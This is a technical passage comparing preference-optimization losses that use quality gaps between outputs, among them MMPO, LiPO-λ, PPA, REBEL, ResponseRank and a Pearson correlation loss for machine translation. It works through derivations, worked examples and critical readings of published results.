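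### The gap as a target probability

With labels from an automatic metric, the better output always wins, so a Bradley-Terry loss widens the gap without limit. Margin matching preference optimization, or MMPO, replaces that certainty with a probability computed from the scores. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, define the target probability p and the loss as

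$$p = \sigma(\gamma m), \qquad L = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The parameter γ converts points of quality into log-odds. The derivative of L with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p, so the loss is lowest at Δ = γm. Kim and colleagues argue that the usual target of 1 contradicts the Bradley-Terry model, in which a preference is certain only when the gap is infinite.

With γ = 0.1 in the running example, the target for y1 over y2 is σ(0.2), or 0.55, under A and σ(2.8), or 0.94, under B. The best-fitting gap is 0.2 under A and 2.8 under B.

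The six pairs also fit together. Quality gaps add up (the gap from y1 to y3 is the gap from y1 to y2 plus the gap from y2 to y3), and so do the targets γm. A flexible enough model can therefore meet all six at once, with scores of s = γq plus a constant. If s is DPO's score, this means

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\gamma q / \beta}$$

which is the solution of the reinforcement learning objective behind DPO, with γq as the reward. With γ = 0.1 and β = 1, MMPO can therefore reach the different optimal probabilities for A and B that DPO could not learn from the labels of a noiseless metric.

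MMPO adds a hyperparameter, γ, that must be tuned. If γ is 0, every target is one half and the model learns nothing about quality; as γ grows, MMPO approaches DPO. Kim and colleagues tuned γ on validation accuracy and got very different values for different labels. For their models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, γ was 1.1 per point on GPT-4's ten-point scale and 0.3 per vote on Reddit, so a one-point gap gives a target of 75% and a one-vote gap gives 57%.

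A finite target can still be large. These runs used β = 0.01, so a one-point gap in GPT-4's ratings corresponds to a target difference of 110 between two log-ratios. Whether training reaches that difference depends on how long the outputs are and how long the run is, as it does with DPO.

### MMPO against DPO

Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on ordinary dialogues, then continued with either DPO or MMPO. They used two datasets. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 training pairs, with GPT-4 ratings for every response. The other dataset was a sample of 55,000 from SHP, a collection of Reddit answers with users' votes. The researchers sampled evenly across vote gaps so that small gaps were well represented. The table gives scores on MT-bench, a chat benchmark on which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10.

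| Model | Data | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B | SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B | SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

Llama 3 8B, which they trained only on UltraFeedback, scored 7.41 with DPO and 7.58 with MMPO.

The UltraFeedback gains are small, and the same experiments give reason to doubt them. When Kim and colleagues removed the 6% of pairs in which both responses had the same rating, DPO's score for the 7B model fell from 7.40 to 6.93. Ties contain no information about which response is better, so it's hard to see why removing them would lower the score by more than three times MMPO's gain of 0.13. More likely, scores vary by more than 0.13 between training runs. Kim and colleagues also reported the checkpoint with the best MT-bench score for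 each method, so they used the same benchmark to select the models and to evaluate them.

The SHP results are harder to dismiss. DPO made the 7B model worse, while MMPO improved it. Half the pairs in the full dataset differ by 7 votes or fewer, and many of those differences probably reflect only who happened to vote. In one example, two answers about the film *Terminator* had 142 and 140 votes. The DPO model gave the first a 96% chance of being preferred, while the MMPO model gave it 69%, close to the 65% target that γ = 0.3 sets for a two-vote gap. Dropping pairs with small gaps also helped DPO, but not as much as switching to MMPO.

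Softening the labels without using the scores may not give the same benefit. Label smoothing subtracts the same constant from every target, which keeps the model's gaps finite, but with UltraFeedback it reduced DPO's score to 7.12. IPO, which gives every pair the same finite target, scored 6.50. These comparisons suggest that the differences between targets matter, although they are also single runs.

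MMPO also improved the 7B model's ability to judge responses. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher, its accuracy rose from 73.0% with DPO to 75.6% with MMPO, although it fell from 73.7% to 71.1% on the safety questions. Separate reward models, trained with either MMPO or the ordinary loss, then picked the best of up to 256 samples. The quality of the picks peaked at 64 samples with the ordinary loss but kept rising with MMPO.

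In June 2024, that 75.6% was the best RewardBench result for a model of its size, but it is now dated. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 87.8% for a 7B reward model. The paper also excludes RewardBench from one of its two averages because some of the test data has leaked into training sets.

### The gap as a weight

Another option is to multiply the loss. INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters from late 2024, uses a scaled Bradley-Terry loss:

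$$L = -\alpha \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The factor α is larger for pairs with a larger difference in quality. A pair with α = 3 has the same effect as three copies of a pair with α = 1.

The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −ασ(−Δ), which is negative at every finite gap, so training always pushes the two outputs further apart and the weight α only changes how hard it pushes. Δ keeps growing for two outputs 2 points apart, but more slowly than for two outputs 28 points apart. In a run of limited length, the pair with the larger weight ends up with a wider gap, but the width depends on the training schedule, as it does with DPO.

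The next table shows the push on two pairs from the example at the start of training, with s = z. A positive push widens the gap. The weight is α = m/30, and the target probability is σ(0.1m).

| Loss | y1 over y2, A | y1 over y2, B | y2 over y3, A | y2 over y3, B | Push stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | no finite gap |
| Weight | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.03 | no finite gap |
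| Target | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.1m |

At first, weights and targets act much alike. Both push hard on the pairs that are 28 points apart and gently on those that are 2 points apart. The exception is the last pair under B, where the model already puts y2 ahead of y3 by 0.4, but the target is 0.2. MMPO therefore narrows the gap, which no positive weight can do, even though y2 is the better translation.

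Weights control which comparisons a reward model favours when it can't satisfy them all. Suppose the model can't distinguish two comparisons, so it must give both the same reward gap, and their labels point in opposite directions with quality gaps of 28 and 2 points. With an order-only loss, the labels cancel out and the best reward gap is 0. With the weights above, the best win probability is 28/30, or 93%, in favour of the 28-point label. With MMPO's targets, it is 70%, the average of 94% and 45%. If the model can satisfy every comparison, the weights don't affect the final answer.

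Meta's Llama 2 used a third formula in its reward model. According to Kim and colleagues, it subtracted a fixed margin μ, set by the rater's stated strength of preference, from the model's gap:

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta - \mu)$$

Adding the margin improved the reward model's accuracy on helpfulness. The margin μ acts as a weight on the loss's push to widen the gap Δ, and that weight depends on the current gap. It equals σ(μ − Δ), which is above one half until Δ reaches μ and then falls toward zero. Because it never reaches zero or changes sign, the loss keeps widening the gap past μ instead of treating μ as a target.

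### LiPO-λ: weights from quality and rank

The weights in LiPO-λ come from web search, where engineers have long trained systems to put the best documents first. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt as the query and the k outputs as the documents. Score sets A and B illustrate the paper's objection to order-only losses.

A standard measure of a search ranking is discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. Let ψ be the quality label on a scale from 0 to 1, and τ_i the place that output i currently has in the model's own ranking. Then

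$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{G_i}{\log_2(1 + \tau_i)}, \qquad G_i = 2^{\psi_i} - 1$$

Good outputs earn more, and every output earns more near the top. LiPO-λ weights the Bradley-Terry loss on each pair by the amount that DCG would change if the two outputs swapped places:

$$\alpha_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left| \frac{1}{\log_2(1 + \tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(1 + \tau_j)} \right|$$

In the running example, let ψ = q/100 and s = z. The model's ranking is y2, y1, y3, y4. The push in the table is the weight times the Bradley-Terry gradient.

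| Pair | Weight, A | Weight, B | Push, A | Push, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 over y2 | 0.009 | 0.121 | 0.005 | 0.067 |
| y1 over y3 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| y1 over y4 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| y2 over y3 | 0.162 | 0.011 | 0.065 | 0.004 |
| y2 over y4 | 0.347 | 0.174 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| y3 over y4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The one pair the model orders wrongly gets the smallest push of the six under A and the largest under B. After the pushes on each output are summed, a gradient step under B raises the score of y1 by 0.12 per unit of step size and lowers that of y2 by 0.02. Under A, it raises y1 by 0.06 and y2 by 0.14, which briefly makes the wrong order worse. This happens because y2 is in first place, where a swap changes DCG the most, and keeping y2, a translation worth 88 points, above y3 and y4 matters far more than fixing a 2-point mistake. As the score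 gaps between y2 and those two outputs widen, the pushes on those pairs fade, and the small push on y1 over y2 should eventually correct the order.

Liu and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dialogue data. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from a 770-million-parameter T5 model. An 11-billion-parameter model then compared all the pairs, and each response's label was its average probability of winning. The quality gaps are therefore differences in average win probability, not in ratings.

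The table shows how often each trained model's responses beat the target responses in the data, according to two judges, the 11B model itself and Google's PaLM 2.

| Loss | Reddit, 11B judge | Reddit, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, 11B judge | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| DPO, Plackett-Luce | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

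The first judge had also supplied the labels and selected the checkpoints, so PaLM 2 is the fairer judge. With PaLM 2 judging, LiPO-λ gained 3.1 points on dialogue and 1.2 on Reddit, though the 95% confidence intervals on Reddit overlap. Human raters favored LiPO-λ more strongly. When choosing among three summaries, they picked LiPO-λ's 40% of the time, compared with 19% and 16% for the two versions of DPO. On dialogue, they picked LiPO-λ's response 27% of the time, compared with 20% for each version of DPO.

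LiPO-λ adds both the gap in quality and the current rank to the loss, and one of Liu and colleagues' tests partly separates their effects. They also trained on the OpenAssistant dataset, where people had ranked three responses without scoring them. The method then gives every ranking the same evenly spaced labels, 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, which carry no information about the true gaps. LiPO-λ still came first, with 27.1% against 25.5% for DPO on pairs, but the validation set had only 155 prompts, so the 1.6-point difference amounts to two or three prompts. This is weak evidence that emphasizing the top of the list helps by itself.

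### PPA: graded labels in pursuit of the right order

LiPO-λ optimises DCG indirectly, by weighting pairs. Permutative preference alignment (PPA) instead uses a smooth version of the measure as its loss. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025) uses the normalised form, NDCG, which divides a ranking's DCG by the DCG of the best possible ranking, so the correct order always scores 1.

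For the model's ranking y2, y1, y3, y4, NDCG is 0.995 under A and 0.922 under B, so the mistake lowers NDCG about 14 times as much under B. Once y1 moves ahead of y2, NDCG is 1 under both, whatever the distances between the model's scores. NDCG thus takes the quality gaps into account when penalizing mistakes, but it sets no target for the gaps between the model's scores.

NDCG changes only when two outputs swap places, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and training can't use it directly. PPA replaces the sorted list with a matrix of probabilities. Row i contains each output's probability of being in i-th place:

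$$\hat P_{i\cdot} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(k + 1 - 2i)\, s - d}{\tau}\right), \qquad d_j = \sum_{l=1}^{k} |s_j - s_l|$$

Here τ is a temperature, not a rank. With τ = 1, the row for first place in the example is 44% for y2, 36% for y1, 20% for y3 and almost nothing for y4. With τ = 0.1, y2 gets 88%. A further step rescales the matrix so that its columns also add up to 1. PPA then computes the expected gain in each place, applies the usual discount and maximises the total.

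Zhao and colleagues argue that this is a better use of training than a Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps rewarding the model for widening gaps that already have the right sign. They report that PPA corrected more misordered pairs than DPO or LiPO. But their argument fits exact NDCG better than the smooth version, because at τ = 1 spreading correctly ordered scores further apart still raises the smooth NDCG. In the 2024 version of the paper, *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024), performance tended to decline when they made the approximation more exact. They suggest that this is because the gradient vanishes where NDCG is flat, and because a strict order forces large distinctions between almost equally good responses.

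They used eight responses per prompt, from UltraFeedback and from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and the reward model ArmoRM labeled them. The table gives the win rate against the same model before preference training, averaged over four tests.

| Loss | Uses the gap | Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair per prompt | no | 57.09 | 67.38 |
| DPO, all pairs | no | 58.68 | 78.25 |
| Plackett-Luce | no | 58.24 | 79.35 |
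| SLiC, which stops pushing at a gap of 1 | no | 59.69 | 79.28 |
| LambdaRank, the weights of LiPO-λ | yes | 58.84 | 80.71 |
| ApproxNDCG, another smooth NDCG | yes | 59.33 | 77.50 |
| PPA | yes | 60.17 | 80.85 |

PPA scores highest with both models, but it leads SLiC by only half a point on one and LambdaRank by only 0.14 on the other. With Mistral, using all pairs instead of one adds 11 points without using the size of the gaps, far more than any later change of loss adds. ApproxNDCG uses the gaps but scores lower than DPO trained on all pairs.

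In another ablation in the 2024 paper, replacing the gain function 2^ψ − 1 with ψ, which changes the relative size of the gaps a little, made no significant difference. None of the ablations replaces the labels with evenly spaced ranks, which would have shown what the gaps contribute. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) also trains on a differentiable NDCG. It supports this choice of measure by reporting that NDCG is a closer match than earlier methods' objectives to how often people prefer a model's responses.

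### The gap as the observation

MMPO starts with a gap and computes the chance that one output wins. But a rater who moves a slider from "much worse" to "much better" has already reported something richer than a win. Generalised Bradley-Terry models treat the slider position c as the random observation. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, write its probability density as

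$$p(c \mid \Delta) = \frac{f(c)\, e^{c\Delta}}{\int f(t)\, e^{t\Delta}\, dt}$$

The function f describes the reports that raters would make about two equally good outputs. A positive gap tilts the distribution towards positive reports. The negative logarithm gives the loss, up to a constant:

$$L = \Phi(\Delta) - c\Delta, \qquad \Phi(\Delta) = \log \int f(t)\, e^{t\Delta}\, dt$$

The derivative of Φ is the model's predicted average report, so the loss is lowest where this average equals the actual report. If the slider has only two positions, −1 and 1, the model is the same as Bradley-Terry apart from the scale of the scores.

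If f is uniform between −1 and 1, the loss becomes

$$L = \log \frac{\sinh \Delta}{\Delta} - c\Delta$$

Let c = m/100 in the example. The best gap between y1 and y2 is then 0.06 under A and 0.88 under B. Unlike MMPO's targets, these gaps are not additive. Under A, the best gaps between neighbours from y1 down to y4 sum to 1.90, but the best gap from comparing y1 and y4 directly is 2.40. Near the end of the slider, a small change in the report corresponds to a large change in the best gap, which becomes infinite at c = 1. This makes sense for a rater who can't move the slider any further, but less sense for a metric whose points are supposed to be worth the same everywhere.

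If f is a bell curve and the slider has no ends, the loss is a squared error:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta - c)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2$$

The best gap is simply c.

Bareilles and colleagues prove that, with such losses, adding one more comparison of maximum strength with a small weight can't shrink the model's gap between the two outputs, provided the scale of reports has a maximum. The proof applies near a minimum of the loss. The guarantee doesn't cover the individual scores, and in their DPO runs on six Llama models, the score of a preferred response sometimes fell. It also doesn't cover mild preferences because, as with y2 and y3, a report of "slightly better" can narrow a gap that is already too wide.

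### The gap as a regression target

REBEL, a reinforcement learning method from 2024, arrives at nearly the same squared error without a model of raters. It works in rounds. In each round it samples outputs, obtains their rewards r from a reward model and minimises

$$\left( \frac{1}{\eta} \left[ \log \frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p_t(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(y_2 \mid x)}{p_t(y_2 \mid x)} \right] - \big( r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) \big) \right)^2$$

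Here p_t is the model at the start of the round, and η controls how far one round can move it. This loss is close to IPO's, but uses the difference in reward where IPO has a constant target. If the model fits every difference exactly, its new probabilities are proportional to p_t e^(ηr).

With matching units, REBEL and MMPO have the same best gap. Their losses are nearly proportional for small gaps but diverge for large ones, because a win probability can't exceed 1. Suppose y1 beats y4 with a quality gap of 60 and a target of 6, and the model's gap has reached 4. The gradient with respect to the model's gap then has size 2 for the Gaussian loss above but only 0.016 for MMPO, because 98.2% and 99.8% are almost the same probability. MMPO therefore learns large gaps less precisely than small ones.

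This is an advantage if the extreme scores are unreliable. In SHP, the top quarter of vote gaps runs from 27 to 43,000. With γ = 0.3, MMPO's target is already 0.9997 at 27 votes, so larger gaps hardly change it. In a regression on raw votes, a few popular posts would account for most of the loss. Outliers are less of a problem with a bounded metric, and squared error makes fuller use of the scale, provided the scores are reliable.

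Liu and colleagues also tried regressing on the scores themselves instead of their differences, using the loss (ψ − s)² with DPO's score as s. The resulting model won only 49.4% of the Reddit comparisons by the 11B judge, against 88.5% for DPO. They conclude that labels for single outputs are not enough without comparisons. Much of the failure probably arose because the scores could not reach most of the labels. The labels in a group average 0.5, and with β = 0.05 a score of 0.5 requires an output to become e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was under the reference model. But the ratio of new to old probability always averages exactly 1 over outputs drawn from the reference model. A loss on differences avoids this problem because any common shift in the scores cancels.

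### Ranking the comparisons

Every method so far needs a number for the gap. Often there is only a hint, such as how quickly a rater answered or whether four raters agreed. ResponseRank, by Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), uses such hints only to put comparisons in order of strength. It sorts n comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and applies the Plackett-Luce model to their gaps:

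$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\Delta_{(i)}}}{1 + \sum_{j=i}^{n} e^{\Delta_{(j)}}}$$

The items in this ranking are comparisons, not outputs. The 1 in the denominator comes from an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0, which always ranks last. Ranking it last makes negative gaps unlikely, which preserves the direction of each preference. With a single comparison, the formula is e^Δ/(1 + e^Δ), the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability.

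The order of the gaps is enough to tell A from B. Under A, the gaps from largest to smallest are y1 over y4 (60 points), y2 over y4 (58), y1 over y3 and y3 over y4 (30 each), y2 over y3 (28), and y1 over y2 (2). Under B, the last two change places. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, the order of the differences fixes the underlying scores up to a linear transformation. In Stevens's terms, a rich enough set of judgements about which of two gaps is bigger yields an interval scale, even if nobody rates the outputs. The training loss still has no natural stopping point. Doubling every score keeps the gaps in the same order and makes a correct ranking more probable, so the gaps still grow without bound.

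Response times show why one might rely so little on the numbers. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, but some people are faster than others overall. ResponseRank therefore sorts comparisons only within a group where the hint should mean the same thing, such as the answers of one rater. In simulations with known scores and artificial differences in speed between groups, it matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy using 61% to 83% as much data. A regression on the simulated times did worse than Bradley-Terry because it treated differences in speed between groups as differences in preference strength.

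Real data were less kind to the idea. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, which has four annotations for each comparison, from a pool of 227 crowdworkers. They ran each method 30 times with different random seeds and tested on RewardBench 2, a newer and separate benchmark. The results depended on the source of the hint:

- Agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, and equalled its final result with about 30% fewer pairs.
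- The annotators' own statements of strength, "slight" or "clear", raised it by 0.6 points, which is well within chance (p = 0.41).
- Response times were no use. The annotators also had to fill in categories and justifications, which probably swamped any trace of how hard the choice had been.

Stated strength is the most direct answer to how much better one output is, so its failure weakens the case for adding gaps to a preference loss. Kaufmann and colleagues blame noisy self-reports and the scarcity of one of the two labels, which limited how many comparisons they could rank. A Bradley-Terry loss can use agreement without modification, by training on all four votes. Their baseline used no information about strength, so the 3-point gain shows that agreement is valuable, but not that ranking comparisons by it is the best way to use it.

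Every gain in this literature calls for caution, because ResponseRank with random strengths also beat Bradley-Terry on held-out MultiPref data after three epochs of training. The ranking loss evidently limits overfitting however the comparisons are ordered. On RewardBench 2, though, only real information about strength helped.

### Levels of quality, and doubts about the ranking

By 2026 some researchers had moved on to the overall level of quality, which gaps leave out. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that gives each response a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings. If π_w and π_l are the distributions for the preferred and rejected responses, the probability of the preference is

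$$P(w \succ l) = \sum_{a} \pi_w(a) \sum_{b < a} \pi_l(b)$$

Training on preferences alone pushes the preferred response towards the top rating and the rejected one towards the bottom, much as Bradley-Terry gaps grow without limit. Also labelling some of the data as good, normal or bad counters this by confining each labelled response's probability to the matching part of the scale.

The extra labels changed accuracy very little. For Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the average over three benchmarks rose by 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 points. With RewardBench included, the average fell slightly for the three smaller models and rose by 0.7 points for the largest. These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can pick the better of two responses, so they don't measure much of its ability to judge how good each response is.

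In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) observe that research on noisy preference labels has mostly dealt with pairs, and they study what to do when the ranking of a whole list is uncertain. This uncertainty matters particularly for weighted losses, because a reward model that overrates one response flips some labels and also gives those errors a large gap, and so a large weight.

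## Maximising the correlation between likelihood and quality

MMPO's targets separate the log-likelihoods of two outputs by γ times their quality gap, so someone has to choose γ. A correlation loss avoids this choice because it is lowest whenever all the outputs for a prompt lie on a rising straight line in a plot of log-likelihood against quality, whatever the line's slope and height. Under score set A, y2 scores 2 points below y1 and y4 scores 60 points below y1, so at the minimum the log-likelihood of y2 is 1/30 of the way down from that of y1 to that of y4. Under B, it is 28/60 of the way down, or almost halfway.

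Wu and colleagues presented a loss of this kind for machine translation at NeurIPS 2025. They call the method calibration to distinguish their goal, a high correlation between likelihood and quality, from the more usual goal of a high expected reward. The method does not aim for calibration in the forecasting sense, where events with a predicted chance of 70% happen 70% of the time.

### From sixteen translations to one number

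Computing the loss for one source sentence takes five steps:

1. Sample k translations. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues queried GPT-4o-mini 16 times per sentence with nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens that together hold a given share of the probability, here 98%.
2. Score each translation with CometKiwi-XXL or another automatic metric. This gives the quality scores q.
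3. Compute the log-likelihood z of each translation under the model in training.
4. Standardise both lists within the group, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
5. Multiply the two standardised values of each translation, average the k products and reverse the sign.

With a tilde for standardised values, the result is

$$\tilde z_i = \frac{z_i - \bar z}{\sigma_z}, \qquad \tilde q_i = \frac{q_i - \bar q}{\sigma_q}, \qquad L_P = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \tilde z_i\, \tilde q_i = -r$$

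The average product of standardised values is Pearson's r, so a lower loss means a higher correlation. In the running example, the loss is −0.96 under A and −0.80 under B.

Wu and colleagues add an ordinary supervised term for the translation with the highest quality score, and the final loss is the plain sum of the two:

$$L_{cal} = L_P + L_{SFT}, \qquad L_{SFT} = -z_{best}$$

In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini writes the translations and the model in training only supplies their likelihoods, so the translations can be scored for quality once, in advance. The drawback is that the model learns to rank another system's translations, which may differ from its own. Wu and colleagues also tried having the model sample its own translations, choosing each token from the five most likely.

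The choice of sampler matters because r is computed over a group of outputs, and one output can dominate it. Without y4, the correlation under B falls from 0.80 to 0.06, so this one bad translation with a low likelihood accounts for nearly all of the original correlation. Under A, the correlation falls from 0.96 to 0.83. A sampler that often produces one terrible translation could make the model look well calibrated even if it ranks the good ones poorly.

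### Why Pearson?

Wu and colleagues favour the loss partly because it uses the values of the scores. MMPO and LiPO-λ also use them, but CPO, the main competing method in translation, does not.

Wu and colleagues also value a "holistic view" of the outputs. The mean, the standard deviation and r all depend on every translation in the group, so each translation affects how the likelihoods of the others change. CPO uses only the best and worst of the sixteen translations and discards the ranking of the other fourteen. This argument supports any loss that uses the whole group, including a Plackett-Luce loss.

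Shifting or rescaling the likelihoods or the scores doesn't change their correlation, so a hard sentence, whose translations are all improbable, counts as much as an easy one. Wu and colleagues expect this to make training more stable across varied inputs. However, the loss also stretches a group of nearly equal scores to the same spread as any other group.

Their last reason is that researchers judge translation metrics by correlation with human scores, so a model trained to correlate its likelihoods with quality should also work as a metric. In *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task*, Wu and Monz (2025) applied the loss to Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, as its only post-training. They then entered the same model in both the translation and quality estimation tasks at WMT, using its average log-likelihood per token as the quality estimate.

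A model can do well on the loss and still do badly as a metric, because the loss computes a correlation among translations of one sentence, while a test of a metric usually pools translations of many sentences. Suppose three translations of one sentence score 90, 80 and 70, with log-likelihoods of −2.0, −2.1 and −2.2. Three translations of an easier sentence score 60, 50 and 40, with log-likelihoods of −0.5, −0.6 and −0.7. Within each group r is 1, but over all six translations it is −0.82. The loss doesn't penalise this, because it measures each group against its own mean. A calibrated model can still do well in a pooled test, but only if the likelihoods of different sentences happen to be comparable or become so as a side effect of training.

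Wu and Monz also found that when the likelihood is used as a metric, the model gives disproportionately high scores to its own translations. Beam search looks for a translation with a high likelihood, so the model's own translations score near the top almost by construction. This problem had not shown up in the original paper because its test data contained none of the model's own translations.

### Which way each output moves

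Training needs the derivative of r with respect to each log-likelihood. Write r as a fraction, C/σ_z, with

$$C = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (z_j - \bar z)\,\tilde q_j$$

When z_i changes, the numerator and the denominator both change:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{\tilde q_i}{k}, \qquad \frac{\partial \sigma_z}{\partial z_i} = \frac{\tilde z_i}{k}$$

(A change in z_i also moves the mean of the group, but this has no effect on C because the standardised scores add up to zero.) The quotient rule then gives

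$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{\sigma_z}\cdot\frac{\tilde q_i}{k} - \frac{C}{\sigma_z^2}\cdot\frac{\tilde z_i}{k} = \frac{\tilde q_i - r\,\tilde z_i}{k\,\sigma_z}$$

The denominator is the same for the whole group, so the numerator decides which outputs rise and which fall. Call it the output's direction.

The straight line that best predicts quality from log-likelihood gives output i a predicted standardised quality of r times its standardised log-likelihood. The direction is the actual standardised quality minus this prediction, so an output becomes more likely if it is better than the line predicts and less likely if it is worse. The table shows the predictions converted back to points.

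| Translation | Score, A | Prediction, A | Direction, A | Score, B | Prediction, B | Direction, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 90 | 79.8 | +0.42 | 90 | 69.8 | +0.95 |
| y2 | 88 | 90.1 | −0.09 | 62 | 77.3 | −0.72 |
| y3 | 60 | 69.6 | −0.39 | 60 | 62.4 | −0.11 |
| y4 | 30 | 28.5 | +0.06 | 30 | 32.6 | −0.12 |

Under B, the model's one serious mistake is rating y2 far too highly, so most of the movement goes into lowering y2 and raising y1. Under A, y2 is almost where it should be, and the largest corrections raise y1 and lower y3.

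Under A, the loss makes y4 slightly more likely, even though it is the worst translation of the four by 30 points. The line predicts a score of 28.5 for an output with a log-likelihood of −2.0, but y4 scores 30, so its likelihood is a little too low relative to the others. A loss that uses only the order of the outputs can't make this correction. The Plackett-Luce loss lowers y4's likelihood under both score sets, because widening the gap between y4 and the rest always reduces that loss.

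Dividing the directions by kσ_z, which is 1.82 here, gives the gradients. Under B, a step of size 0.5 on the log-likelihoods raises r from 0.80 to 0.96 and puts y1 ahead of y2. Under A, a step of the same size raises r from 0.96 to 0.99, but y2 is still ahead of y1 by 0.06. The correlation can therefore be 0.99 with the wrong translation in first place, if that translation scores only 2 points below the best one.

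### The brake in the gradient

The second part of the direction, r times the standardised log-likelihood, acts as a brake. It is there because Wu and Monz specify that the gradient passes through the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihoods as well as the log-likelihoods themselves. If a programmer treated those two statistics as constants, this part would disappear and the direction would be the standardised score, much as in some forms of reinforcement learning. Under A, y4 would then have a direction of −1.51 at every step, however unlikely it had already become.

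The gradient of the Pearson loss is zero once the plot of likelihood against quality is a rising straight line. The loss therefore has a stopping point, which a Bradley-Terry loss on noiseless labels lacks. Where it stops depends on the relative quality gaps between outputs, whereas IPO uses a constant target.

How strong is the push before that? Squaring the directions and adding them up gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(\tilde q_i - r\,\tilde z_i\right)^2 = k\,(1 - r^2)$$

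The push is therefore strongest when r is 0 and weakens as r approaches −1 or 1. In the example it is about twice as strong under B as under A. But for a given spread of likelihoods, a group with r = −0.95, which the model ranks almost exactly backwards, gets no stronger a push than one with r = 0.95. A Bradley-Terry loss handles such groups better, because its gradient on a pair grows towards its maximum as the pair becomes more badly misordered. This difference may rarely matter in translation, where the complaint about existing models is that the correlation is low, which is when the Pearson loss pushes hardest.

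### What the supervised term is for

The four directions add to zero under A and under B, as they do in any group. Standardising subtracts the group's mean, so shifting every log-likelihood by the same amount does not change r. If every log-likelihood in the example fell by 5, the loss would stay the same, although the typical token in these translations would be about 150 times less likely. The lost probability would have to go to other outputs, which nobody has sampled or scored.

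The Pearson loss doesn't reward a higher average likelihood, so a model could in principle reach r = 1 on its samples while mostly producing other outputs. Wu and colleagues add the supervised term, which they describe as a regulariser that keeps the model's distribution grounded in high-quality translations, because the correlation alone does not constrain the absolute scale of the likelihoods. CPO's fine-tuning term guards against a similar drift.

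The two terms need not conflict, since raising all four log-likelihoods by the same amount makes y1 more likely and leaves r unchanged. But they can differ greatly in strength. If the supervised term is minus the average log-likelihood per token, it pushes y1 upwards with a gradient of size 1, while the Pearson loss's gradient on y1 has size 0.23 under A and 0.52 under B. In this example, most of the effect on y1 therefore comes from ordinary fine-tuning on the best sample. The Pearson loss's share falls as the likelihoods spread out, because its gradient shrinks and the supervised gradient does not. Any test of the method needs a comparison with fine-tuning on the best sample alone, and Wu and colleagues include one.

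The supervised term doesn't determine the slope of the line. The Pearson loss is equally low whether y1 is slightly more probable than y4 or a million times more probable, provided y2 and y3 fall in the right places between them. MMPO fixes the slope through γ, and REBEL through η. Here it depends on the starting model, the learning rate and the length of training. To a first approximation, a gradient step doesn't change the spread of the log-likelihoods, but a step of finite size increases it slightly. In the step under B, their standard deviation grew from 0.46 to 0.48.

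### Two outputs are not enough

Most preference datasets contain two responses per prompt, and the Pearson loss gives no gradient on them, even when both responses have scores. Standardising two different numbers always gives +1 and −1, so the correlation is 1 if the model has the pair in the right order and −1 if it does not, however large the gap in likelihood or score. The loss is therefore flat except for a jump from 1 to −1 where the model's order changes from wrong to right. A model that has the pair backwards gets the worst possible loss but no gradient to improve it.

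If we subtract the mean from each list and treat the results as vectors in a space with k dimensions, r is the cosine of the angle between them. Wu and colleagues use the same fact when they reduce the loss to a dot product between two normalised lists. In the example, the angle is 17 degrees under A and 37 degrees under B. Training rotates the vector of log-likelihoods towards the vector of scores. With k = 2, both vectors must lie on the same line, so the angle between them can only be 0 or 180 degrees and training cannot gradually reduce it.

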